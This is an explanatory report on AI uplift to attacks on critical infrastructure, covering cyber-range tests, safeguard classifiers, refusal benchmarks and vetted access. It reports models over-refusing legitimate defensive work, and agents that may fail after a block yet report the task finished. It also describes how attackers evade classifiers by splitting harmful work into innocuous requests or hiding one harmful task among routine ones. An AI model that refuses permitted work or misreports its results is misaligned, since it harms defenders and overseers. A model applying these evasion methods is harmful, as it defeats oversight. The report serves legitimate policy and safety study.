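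Part of that rise may also come from better recognition. Investigators can identify an AI-assisted attack only if it leaves signs they know to look for, and agencies spent the autumn publishing those signs. The NCSC says that current attacks of this kind are noisy and so easy to detect, but warns that future tools may be quieter. If they are, agencies could recognise fewer attacks even as the real number rises.

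### More attempts at the same weaknesses

The NCSC agreed with CISA that AI has changed the speed and scale of attacks but not the weaknesses they exploit. It added that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. Dragos had drawn a similar conclusion from the Monterrey files months earlier.

CISA says that attackers now target more organisations and try a greater variety of routes into each one. Trying more routes raises the chance of success at a single organisation, even if no individual route has become easier, so it would be a mistake to infer that the uplift from AI is small.

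This example uses invented numbers to show how large the effect can be. Suppose each route into an organisation has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. An intruder working by hand has time to try five routes at each of ten organisations a month. With the strongest AI model, the intruder can try 50 routes at each of 100 organisations, and with a weaker model, 25 routes at each of 50.

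| Method | Routes tried at each organisation | Organisations tried in a month | Chance of getting into each | Break-ins in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 5 | 10 | 4.9% | 0.5 |
| Weaker model | 25 | 50 | 22.2% | 11.1 |
| Strongest model | 50 | 100 | 39.5% | 39.5 |

The intruder commits about 80 times as many break-ins with the strongest model as by hand, without learning anything new. Removing access to both models would prevent about 99% of those break-ins. Removing access to only the strongest would prevent about 72%, because the intruder would switch to the weaker one.

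The example also shows why the NCSC emphasises basic security so heavily. If an organisation has closed every route the intruder knows, each has a 0% chance of working, and trying 50 of them is no better than trying five. The uplift therefore applies to attacks on organisations that have left known weaknesses open, as many OT owners have.

The figure of 80 is only an illustration, because real routes are not independent and noisy attempts may lead defenders to shut the intruder out before the fiftieth attempt. But a real case follows the same general pattern. In February 2026, Amazon researchers said that a small group had used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 network security devices in dozens of countries, according to Claims Journal.

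The NCSC said that AI tools provide "no new capability" and also that they contribute to "an uplift in capability", which can be confusing. The first phrase seems to refer to techniques and the second to how much an attacker can get done. The second matters more when judging a restriction, because a utility suffers the same damage whether the method was new or old.

The finding about weaknesses may not last either, because it describes the attacks that agencies have investigated, and AI can also find unknown flaws. In October 2026, AI helped to discover two critical flaws in a programming language that about 70% of websites depend on, and governments and companies had to make urgent updates. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports this alongside the NCSC's view that attackers are more likely to use AI to scale up existing methods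 than to find new flaws.

The same tools also help defenders, so the change in risk to the public is smaller than the attackers' uplift alone suggests. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes work with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Researchers there used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, to look for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. This took far less time than it would have without Claude. But David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on.

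### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures their hacking ability on cyber ranges. A range is a simulated network with several machines and an objective, such as taking full control. AISI gives a model access to the range and records how far it gets without human help.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

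AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a corporate network, not a power station. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

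Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. A person's 20 hours of work on the easier network would cost $1,000 at an assumed wage of $50 an hour. An attacker paying $50 per attempt can afford to try many more targets than one paying a specialist, which would raise *n* in the formula.

AISI also has a range with industrial controls, called Cooling Tower. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in the April evaluation, but AISI noted that this was weak evidence about operational technology (OT), because the model had got stuck in the parts of the range that represent ordinary IT. A newer version of Mythos Preview later solved the range in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

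| Range | What it represents | First models to solve it | Runs solved | 95% confidence interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | Better-defended company network | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
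| Zero Energy | Better-defended company network | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The last column shows that ten attempts establish little. The other models that AISI had tried on Cooling Tower by June solved it in none of their ten attempts, but a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten attempts in about one of every 18 such tests. A score of zero on so few attempts is therefore a poor reason to leave a model unrestricted. The Zero Energy results are much more reliable, because chance can't plausibly explain 23 successes in 23 completed runs.

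AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking requests for the Zero Energy test, so the result shows what the models can do rather than what a member of the public can get them to do. To measure the effect of a restriction, a tester would have to run the same range with the safeguards on and compare the scores. The range also had no security team watching it, and an error in its setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9.

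These tests do not measure uplift directly, because the model works alone. A direct measurement would give the same task to two groups of people with similar skills, let only one group use the model, and compare how many in each group succeed. Comparing models does help estimate how much ability an attacker would lose if one model were withheld, which depends on the attacker's best alternative. Withholding GPT-6.2 Astra would take away the entire ability to break into a network like Zero Energy if the best alternative were GPT-5.6 Sol, but almost nothing if it were GPT-6 Astra.

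### Epoch AI's review of Claude Mythos

A range gives one score for a whole attack, so it does not show which part of the work a new model has made easier. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separates two of these parts: finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined the scores from about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. Scores had risen along a fairly straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics had said the two models were about equal, and Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to tests of an early version of Mythos that performed close to GPT-5.5.

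The gain in finding flaws was much less clear. Anthropic had given the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But the programme also came with up to $100 million in free use of AI, so the organisations were searching far harder than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

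Epoch AI had some evidence that they would have. The maintainers of one heavily checked software library had already scanned it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, a minor one, and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate the model's abilities.

The same problem affects estimates of how much AI helps attackers. If attacks increase after a new model is released, the cause may be the model, a larger number of attackers, or higher spending by them. Investigators would need to know how much effort went into the attacks, but criminals do not report this.

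Epoch AI concluded that if such a model were widely available, software owners would probably have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. OT owners would find this hardest because they often have to wait for a planned outage to make repairs. Newer models have since appeared, so the seven-month lead describes Mythos Preview at its release, not the current gap between models.

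### How a range differs from a live plant

AISI says that its April ranges were easier targets than many real networks. They had no active defenders, lacked security tools that companies often use, and imposed no penalty on a model for setting off alarms. In a real network, an alarm may lead someone to disconnect the intruder, so repeated attempts help less than on a range. A model with a 30% success rate has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts, but if the first failure alerts the defenders, the chance may stay close to 30%.

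Zero Energy removed some of these differences by adding stronger controls, but no corporate network includes the physical process. An attacker who controls an office network can usually copy or encrypt files immediately. In a plant, the attacker also needs to know what each valve or breaker does and how the process will respond. Operators may notice an odd reading and take over by hand, and separate safety equipment may shut the process down before any damage occurs.

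The consultancy Booz Allen tested AI agents closer to that final stage in an isolated operational technology (OT) laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios. They went from a break-in at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, adapted when something blocked them, and moved physical equipment.

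Booz Allen's test is the strongest public evidence that AI can help with the OT part of an attack, and it makes the failed attempt at Monterrey less reassuring. The Monterrey intruder used models available in the winter of 2025 to 2026, and Booz Allen published its results in October. However, an attacker who can move equipment can't necessarily cause an accident. Opening a valve may spoil a batch, trigger a shutdown or have no important effect, depending on the plant. The test shows that an agent can reach and operate unfamiliar controls, but not that it can plan a dangerous effect on a process it has never seen.

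A range can also be harder than a real target. A real attacker can pick the weakest of thousands of organisations, such as a plant whose control screens are exposed to the internet, while a model on a range has to attack the target it is given. AISI also limited how much computing power each model could use in the April tests, and expected scores to keep rising if the limit were raised.

For these reasons, a success rate on a range does not predict how an attack on a particular utility would go. It is more useful for tracking change, since AISI can test successive models on the same network. If one model solves none of the runs and its successor solves all of them, a restriction that seemed unnecessary for the first may need to be reconsidered.

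### The NCSC's forecast to 2028

In November 2026 the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that there would be an AI-powered ransomware attack on UK infrastructure by 2028. On the fixed scale British intelligence analysts use, that means a probability of roughly 80% to 90%. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports that Horne also saw "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in the number of incidents within months. According to RUSI, the NCSC had made a related but less confident forecast in June, that by 2028 attackers would "likely" (roughly 55% to 75%) use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure.

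The November forecast is narrower than the headlines about it. A single attack would make it true, even one that affected no physical equipment. For example, the forecast would be correct if the criminals who locked the office computers at Romanian Waters did the same to a British water company with malware that used AI, without interrupting the water supply.

The NCSC expected hostile states to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by 2028, and named China as the state best placed to use it against critical infrastructure. The UK and the EU blamed Russia's FSB security service for the December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid, which could have left 500,000 people without electricity if it had worked. The NCSC did not present that attack as an AI attack, and the case suggests that *p*₀ and *H*₀ are already high for the best-resourced attackers. Taking AI away from them would leave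 most of the danger.

*National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the NCSC expects attackers up to 2028 to use AI mainly to speed up and extend existing methods, rather than to hand whole attacks to autonomous systems. Four weeks later, AISI announced that two models had broken into Zero Energy without human help. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* said that the progress of such models had changed the risk calculation for every organisation.

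The AISI result does not refute the forecast, because attackers may not choose to do everything the test shows a model can do. Criminals may keep a person in charge because an unsupervised agent could attack the wrong company or be detected. But a run that costs $50 gives them a reason to accept that risk, so the forecast about autonomous attacks now looks less likely to hold than the one about ransomware.

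Even if the predicted attack happens, it will not show how much AI added. Criminals who use AI-powered malware against a hospital might have succeeded with ordinary malware, in which case restricting AI would not have protected it. A proposed British law would make regulated organisations report significant incidents to the NCSC within 24 hours. That would improve the count of attacks, but it would help estimate AI's contribution only if investigators also recorded which parts of each attack the AI had done and whether the attackers could have done them without it.

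## Choosing which requests a model should block

A developer that restricts a model needs a rule for which requests to block. A safety classifier must be able to apply the rule within seconds, usually without information about who is asking. Anthropic has published a detailed rule for Claude Fable 5. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had released one underlying model as two products. It released Fable 5 to the public and limited Mythos 5, which has the cybersecurity blocks lifted, to vetted defenders and infrastructure operators.

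### Anthropic's four classes

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests by how much the activity offers attackers compared with defenders.

| Class | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Sabotaging physical processes; writing ransomware; hiding from security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits; security assessments of industrial control systems | Block, for now |
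| Low-risk dual use | Surveying systems that anyone can reach over the internet; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Configuring firewalls; analysing logs; installing updates; responding to an incident | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic prohibits the sabotage of physical processes such as power and water supply. It treats security assessments of industrial control systems, the operational technology (OT) that runs these processes, as high-risk dual use, because the assessor imitates an attacker. Fable 5 blocks both, so most users will not notice the distinction. It matters to professionals because Anthropic expects to block high-risk dual-use work only until it can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate, and it describes no such plan for sabotage.

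Anthropic blocks several techniques that it acknowledges defenders regularly use, such as evading security software, which testers do to check that the software works. It blocks them because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks.

The low-risk class affects infrastructure owners directly, because it includes the search for their own exposed control devices that American agencies recommend.

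The four classes do not cover everything an intruder might ask for. For example, they include deceptive emails that deliver malicious software but not those that only trick an employee, which Anthropic treats as fraud. Separate classifiers cover some of the omitted topics.

The September version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains how the company applies the classes. A small detector called a probe reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which examines the conversation. The results from the probe and the second model together determine whether the request is blocked. On most of Anthropic's products, a blocked request goes to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 therefore gives users no more help with cybersecurity tasks than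 Opus 4.8 does.

So a blocked user loses only the difference between the two models and may still get an answer from Opus 4.8. This makes a false positive less disruptive for an engineer, but an attacker also gets whatever help Opus 4.8 provides.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the safety margin means a request must look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected the extra false positives to frustrate users, but accepted them so it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

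A common way to set a margin is to have the classifier score how dangerous each request looks and block everything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold widens the margin, so the classifier misses fewer attackers who disguise their requests as innocent, but it also blocks more people with innocent requests. Each further widening tends to stop fewer attackers for every innocent person it blocks, because fewer attackers remain among the requests that look safer.

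The table illustrates this with the same invented provider, which receives 1,000 malicious requests and 999,000 legitimate ones. It again assumes that a wrong block costs $20 and that one block in ten prevents an attack. The last two columns describe only the requests added at each step.

| Safety margin | Malicious requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Extra legitimate blocks per extra malicious one | Break-even harm for the step |
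|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 800 | 4,995 | 6 | $1,250 |
| Medium | 950 | 19,980 | 100 | $20,000 |
| Wide | 990 | 49,950 | 749 | $150,000 |

The wide margin as a whole breaks even when an attack does about $10,100 of harm, as calculated earlier. But going from medium to wide stops only 40 more malicious requests and blocks 29,970 more legitimate ones, so that step is worthwhile only if the average attack does at least about $150,000 of harm. A developer that looked only at the total could easily widen the margin too far. The step may be worth taking for requests to help attack a power station, but probably not for requests to help attack an ordinary website.

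This calculation leaves out one benefit of a wide margin. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past a classifier, and if the margin is wide, a user who finds one gets answers to requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic says the bypass that led to the June 2026 restrictions was of this kind.

Anthropic revised the safeguards in September, after users complained of too many blocks. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. A developer can reduce interventions by allowing requests it used to block, narrowing the margin, or making the classifier more accurate. The System Card shows that Anthropic allowed more searches for software flaws and reduced mistakes on defensive work, but kept a wide margin because Fable 5.1 was more capable. The 60% therefore reflects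 both a policy change and better accuracy, so it does not measure how far the false positive rate fell.

Anthropic has also changed which requests it blocks in other fields. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes changes that make the biology classifier trigger for many fewer benign requests.

Anthropic's own tests show a trade-off between allowing defensive coding work and blocking forbidden requests. Fable 5.1 blocked less defensive work than Fable 5 but more than Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model. Sonnet 5, however, did not block all the forbidden searches for flaws in compiled programs.

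### Blocking only what other models cannot do

Anthropic's rule is to block searches only for software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, so what it blocks depends on its competitors' models. As those models improve, the rule covers fewer flaws, even if Fable itself stays the same, and Anthropic has to keep testing those models. The least cautious developer of a strong model in effect sets the limit for everyone, unless a government imposes one rule on all developers.

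Anthropic does not extend the rule to the rest of its list. It blocks help with writing exploits even for well-known flaws, because attackers can build exploits from public reports and patches. It also blocks sabotage and ransomware, even if a competitor's model would help with them.

In September, Anthropic began allowing all Fable users to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form that customers usually receive, because attackers are more likely to lack the source code. This distinction suits software makers better than infrastructure owners. A water utility rarely has the source code for its controllers, so a technician who wants to check one often has only the compiled program, as an attacker would.

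### Scoring a request on five properties

Anthropic's classes begin with a list of activities. The framework Linder and colleagues published in February 2026 instead scores what each request would contribute to an attack and to defence.

| Property | What it measures | Lowest and highest ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out by answering | Almost none; nearly all |
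| Offensive risk | How much harm the answer could do if the user meant harm | Negligible; catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer contains | Non-expert; more than ten years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible; essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often legitimate users make such a request | Almost never; routinely |

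These properties correspond closely to the quantities in the earlier decision rule. Offensive risk represents the harm an attack would do. Contribution and complexity together indicate uplift, since an answer adds most when it completes much of the task and requires skills the attacker lacks. Defensive benefit and frequency indicate how much legitimate users would lose from a block. Complexity adds to that loss, because a difficult answer helps most when a defender could not have worked it out.

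Linder and colleagues developed the properties by asking security experts to write requests and rate them while ignoring any stated purpose. The experts then looked for pairs of requests that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different decisions, and changed the properties until they found no more obvious pairs. The ratings are therefore organised expert judgement rather than measurements.

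The properties can distinguish between requests that look alike. In one pair, the user wants a program to start automatically, either on an office computer or on network equipment. Established classifications of attack techniques treat the two requests identically. Linder and colleagues rate the network equipment request as riskier because such requests are less often legitimate, require more skill and concern devices where intrusions are harder to detect. Intrusions are often hard to detect in OT too, so a similar distinction would be useful there.

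Developers who use the framework still have to decide what to block. Linder and colleagues illustrate this with three example policies. The strictest allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate, while the other two consider all five properties. One test request is for a more secure configuration of an organisation's internet addresses. It contributes almost nothing to an attack and has significant defensive benefit, but the experts rated its potential risk as medium. The strictest policy blocks it, and the other two allow it.

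A developer would also need to automate the ratings, which the paper leaves to future work. Even experienced professionals sometimes disagreed, particularly about how common a request was, because they had worked in different organisations. The authors suggest using real traffic data instead of opinion to rate how common a request is.

### How ten models drew the line

Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, tested whether models help with safer security requests while refusing riskier ones. They took 430 examples of vulnerable software and made three separate requests about each:

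- **Analysis:** find and explain a flaw.
- **Proof of concept:** demonstrate that the flaw is real, for example by making the program crash.
- **Exploit:** use the flaw to achieve something an attacker would want, such as reading private data.

The middle request, for a proof of concept, is the hardest to judge, because one proof of concept may only crash a program while another is almost a finished attack. Three security experts rated each from 1 to 4, with higher ratings for those that left an attacker less work to do. For the main results, the researchers counted ratings of 1 and 2 as safe and 3 and 4 as risky. They also counted all analysis as safe and all exploits as risky. This gave a total of 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

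To check the ratings, the researchers asked two AI models to write exploits with and without a working proof of concept. When given a proof of concept rated 4, the first model's successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 27, and the second's from 21 to 26. The ratings therefore measure something real, but the line between safe and risky is blurred. Pairs of experts gave the same rating only 52.5% of the time, and they disagreed about whether a proof of concept was safe or risky in about one case in six.

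Hardly any of the ten models distinguished well between the two groups.

| Models | Safe proofs of concept refused | Risky proofs of concept refused |
|---|---|---|
| Five closed models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 12.8% |
| Three open-weight models | Few or none | Few or none |

Opus 4.8 refused the safer requests more often than the riskier ones. The five strictest models refused every exploit request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of safe requests.

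Saebo and colleagues score each model by adding the share of safe requests it answered to the share of risky ones it refused, then subtracting one. A perfect model scores 1, and one that answers at random scores about 0. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 0.724, but a crude rule that answers every analysis request and refuses everything else, regardless of the details, would score 0.733.

This result depends partly on what counts as safe. A cautious developer may reasonably want a model to refuse every proof of concept. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra would score 0.99, because it answered 425 of the 430 analysis requests. Opus 5.5 would still score just 0.51, because it answered only about half of them.

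The open-weight models completed 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check. An attacker refused by the strictest models can therefore turn to a capable open-weight model instead, at least for flaws like these.

Filters and switches to another model accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, while the models themselves declined only 28 times. This suggests that anyone auditing a restriction should test the whole service as users receive it. Training models to refuse may still be useful, since a filter often stopped the request before the model could decline it.

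A filter can also act too late. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra produced a working proof of concept or exploit before the refusal. This is relevant to Fable because its blocked cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. The researchers did not test Fable, but Opus 4.8 completed 21.6% of the risky requests they could check.

The researchers added the user's reason for asking, such as coursework or an authorised test, to a smaller set of 50 tasks. Three of the five models changed little. One refused fewer risky requests, and Opus 5.5 answered fewer safe ones. These results support Linder and colleagues' decision to ignore stated purposes. The Opus 5.5 result also means that an honest explanation can sometimes make a model less helpful.

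Saebo and colleagues ran each model only once. Their tests also covered work on software flaws, so the results do not show how often the models refuse plant engineers' questions about configuration and maintenance.

### Four requests about a water plant

The next table classifies four requests under both schemes. The five-property ratings are illustrative, although Linder and colleagues rated broadly similar requests for help analysing logs and configuring firewalls.

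| Request | Anthropic's class for Fable 5 | Likely five-property ratings | Decision under the five properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plant engineer wants help reading logs | Benign: allow | Almost no contribution to an attack; negligible risk; significant benefit; common | Allow |
| An engineer is configuring a firewall | Benign: allow | Little contribution; low or medium risk; essential benefit; fairly common | Allow, except under a very strict policy |
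| A contractor is assessing a control system with permission | High-risk dual use: block | Meaningful contribution; high risk; significant benefit; uncommon | Depends on the policy |
| Someone wants to disrupt a physical process | Prohibited: block | Large contribution; catastrophic risk; negligible benefit; almost never legitimate | Block |

Both schemes allow the engineer to get help with the logs, but the classifier may block the request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. Logs from a recently attacked plant may contain traces of the attacker's commands, so a request that would pass on an ordinary day could set off the classifier during an emergency.

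Whether to block a firewall request depends on what the engineer wants to change. Closing an unused connection makes the plant safer, but opening one so that a supplier can reach the controllers from home may expose them to attack. Anthropic's benign class covers defensive configuration, so the classifier has to determine whether a change is defensive. The five properties help because the classifier can use them to rate the benefit and risk of each change separately.

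The schemes differ most over the contractor. Anthropic blocks security assessments of industrial control systems as a single class. Under the five properties, a developer could let the model do parts of the job, such as checking a network diagram for missing barriers, but not let it try to break in. The contractor's permission doesn't affect either decision, because anyone can claim to have it. Linder and colleagues suggest giving more help to users who have proved their identity, with several levels of checking.

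A request to disrupt a process is easy to identify only when the user states that aim openly. Anthropic describes sabotage as manipulating physical processes by digital means, which control engineers do legitimately every day. Stopping a pump may be maintenance or an attack, depending on who does it and what else is happening at the plant. The description has the advantage of not mentioning motive, so it can also cover a reckless intruder who changes a setting only to show off.

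An attacker can also hide a harmful task among routine ones. Linder and colleagues describe a request to update a hospital's backup power system in which most of the tasks are ordinary maintenance but one could delay emergency power. They give the request their highest risk rating because patients could die. A classifier that sorted requests by general topic might allow it.

Neither scheme deals well with an attacker who splits the work into many small requests. Each one may look like the engineer's question about logs or firewalls, and the answers become dangerous only when combined. Linder and colleagues think this was part of what went wrong in the Chinese-linked espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. A provider has to examine a user's requests together to catch this kind of attack. Anthropic looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, but by then the attacker may already have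 the answers.

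## Measuring the cost to defenders and vetting users

A plant engineer's logs and a contractor's security assessment are both legitimate work that a classifier may block. To judge a restriction, one needs to know how often this happens and what each block costs the defender. A sound measurement would have five steps:

1. Collect requests from people doing legitimate security work and record the task each belongs to.
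2. Send each request several times to the complete service, including its filters and any weaker model it falls back on.
3. Have people read the answers and note which were complete, which were poor and which never came.
4. Divide the wrong blocks by the legitimate requests, separately for each task.
5. Find out what the defenders did next and how much time they lost.

The best-known studies do only part of this.

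### The Scale AI study

In March 2026, researchers at the AI company Scale AI published the first large measurement of refusals based on real defenders' requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. It counted how often each of three models refused.

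| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All prompts | 12.2% |
| Sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| Sent to GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Sent to Llama 3.3, an open-weight model | 6.6% |
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With words associated with attacks | 30.5% |
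| Without such words | 11.2% |
| With a statement that the user was authorised | 21.8% |
| Without such a statement | 11.6% |

The models refused more often when students said they were authorised. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such statements with jailbreaks, since attackers often falsely claim to be authorised. When the researchers removed the statements and kept the technical request, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Chance may explain part of that fall, because a model sometimes answers a request it has just refused, and the paper doesn't mention rerunning the requests with their original wording.

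The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for prompts that had both attack-related words and a statement of authorisation. But the published percentages imply there were only about ten such prompts. Five refusals out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 81%.

The researchers also trained a program to predict which prompts the models would refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.572 using only the attack-related words and authorisation statements, and 0.827 using a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning. The models therefore seem to have refused requests that broadly resembled harmful ones, rather than reacting to single words. Defenders can't easily avoid that resemblance, because they have to ask about the attack they are trying to stop.

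The study tested models from 2024, so its rates are a poor guide to current products. Students wrote the prompts, and professionals may ask different questions. None of the eight task categories specifically concerns operational technology (OT). Also, not every refusal was clearly a mistake. One student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, a request a cautious developer might refuse from anyone.

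The researchers detected refusals by searching the responses for typical phrases. To check this method, three of them read 200 responses and counted 35% as refusals, while the detector counted 50%. The detector agreed with the readers on 80% of the responses, which means that it was wrong about 35 of the 100 responses it counted as refusals and missed five refusals among the other 100. These figures do not support the researchers' conclusion that their published rates were upper bounds.

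The detector flagged only 12.2% of the full set, so the sample must have contained an unusually large share of flagged answers. If the same error rates apply to all 2,390 prompts, there were about 294 real refusals, very close to the 291 that the detector flagged. The overall rate therefore looks reasonable, although the estimate depends heavily on those five missed refusals.

The rates for individual tasks are less reliable. The detector treated phrases such as "potentially malicious" as signs of refusal, but a helpful answer about malware might well contain one, so the 34.3% rate for malware analysis could be too high.

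### Counted rates for 2026 models

Saebo and colleagues' tests are the best independent measurement of 2026 models, but they cover only work on software flaws. Most of the available figures for the wider range of defensive work come from the developers.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks and covers sessions of every kind, so it is not a false positive rate. If 4,000 of every 100,000 sessions involved security work, and the classifiers intervened in all of those and no others, the overall rate would be 4%, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement. A security team therefore cannot tell from the 5% figure how often its own work will be blocked.

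Anthropic has hinted that the rate for security work is much higher. Its help page for the Fable models says that they can assist with routine cybersecurity tasks but that users should expect "high fallback rates". The page also says that Anthropic charges for some requests it blocks before the model answers, but only in the categories where it makes the fewest mistakes. As of September, these categories were biology, the development of advanced AI models, and attempts to copy Claude's abilities, but not cybersecurity.

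The 60% improvement in September is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes it both as a cut in false positives and as a cut in interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Neither means much without a starting rate, because a 60% cut would reduce a rate of 50% to 20%, but a rate of 5% to 2%.

### What users complained about

Complaints about Fable 5 began within a day of its release. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes a user whose session switched to Opus 4.8 although he had typed only a greeting. He said this happened in nearly every session on his account, which suggests a fault unrelated to his wording. Another user could not get help editing a security architect's CV.

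Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, complained to the trade publication CSO that the system had sent his routine incident response, detection and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8. In July, after Anthropic had added a stricter classifier, it-daily's *False Positives* reported that developers who asked Fable 5 to look for unused lines in their code were sometimes switched to the older model.

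These anecdotes can't be used to calculate an error rate, because people whose requests go through have no reason to file a bug report. The anecdotes do show which kinds of mistake occur, and Anthropic has confirmed the general pattern. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at the company, told Fortune (2026) that it knew some benign requests would initially be blocked. Anthropic also said that the July classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

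The switch to Opus 4.8 makes a block less disruptive, but it is automatic only in Anthropic's own apps. Customers who connect their software directly to the model have to set up the switch themselves, and until they do, a blocked request stops.

Blocked requests matter most in automated defence. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a blocked request or do the work by hand, while an agent may fail without anyone noticing and report that it has finished. A utility that uses an agent to respond to intrusions should therefore test what the agent does after a request is blocked.

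Frequent blocks can also drive customers away. Joseph Perla, whose company routes users' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the blocks. Defenders can switch to another model, as attackers can, so they lose less as long as some capable model will answer.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

The main proposed remedy is vetted access. A classifier can't verify a user's claim to be authorised, and the Scale AI study suggests that making the claim may even backfire. Vetting ties proof of authorisation to the account, so the user doesn't have to argue for it in each conversation.

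OpenAI began a pilot in February 2026, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). It soon planned to admit thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access in May:

- **Default:** the public model with its standard safeguards.
- **Trusted access:** fewer blocks for verified defenders who review code, analyse malware, design ways to detect intrusions or check that a patch works. OpenAI continued to block password theft, the deployment of malware and attacks on other people's systems.
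- **GPT-5.5-Cyber:** a more permissive model for authorised penetration testing and similar work, which OpenAI first offered as a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure.

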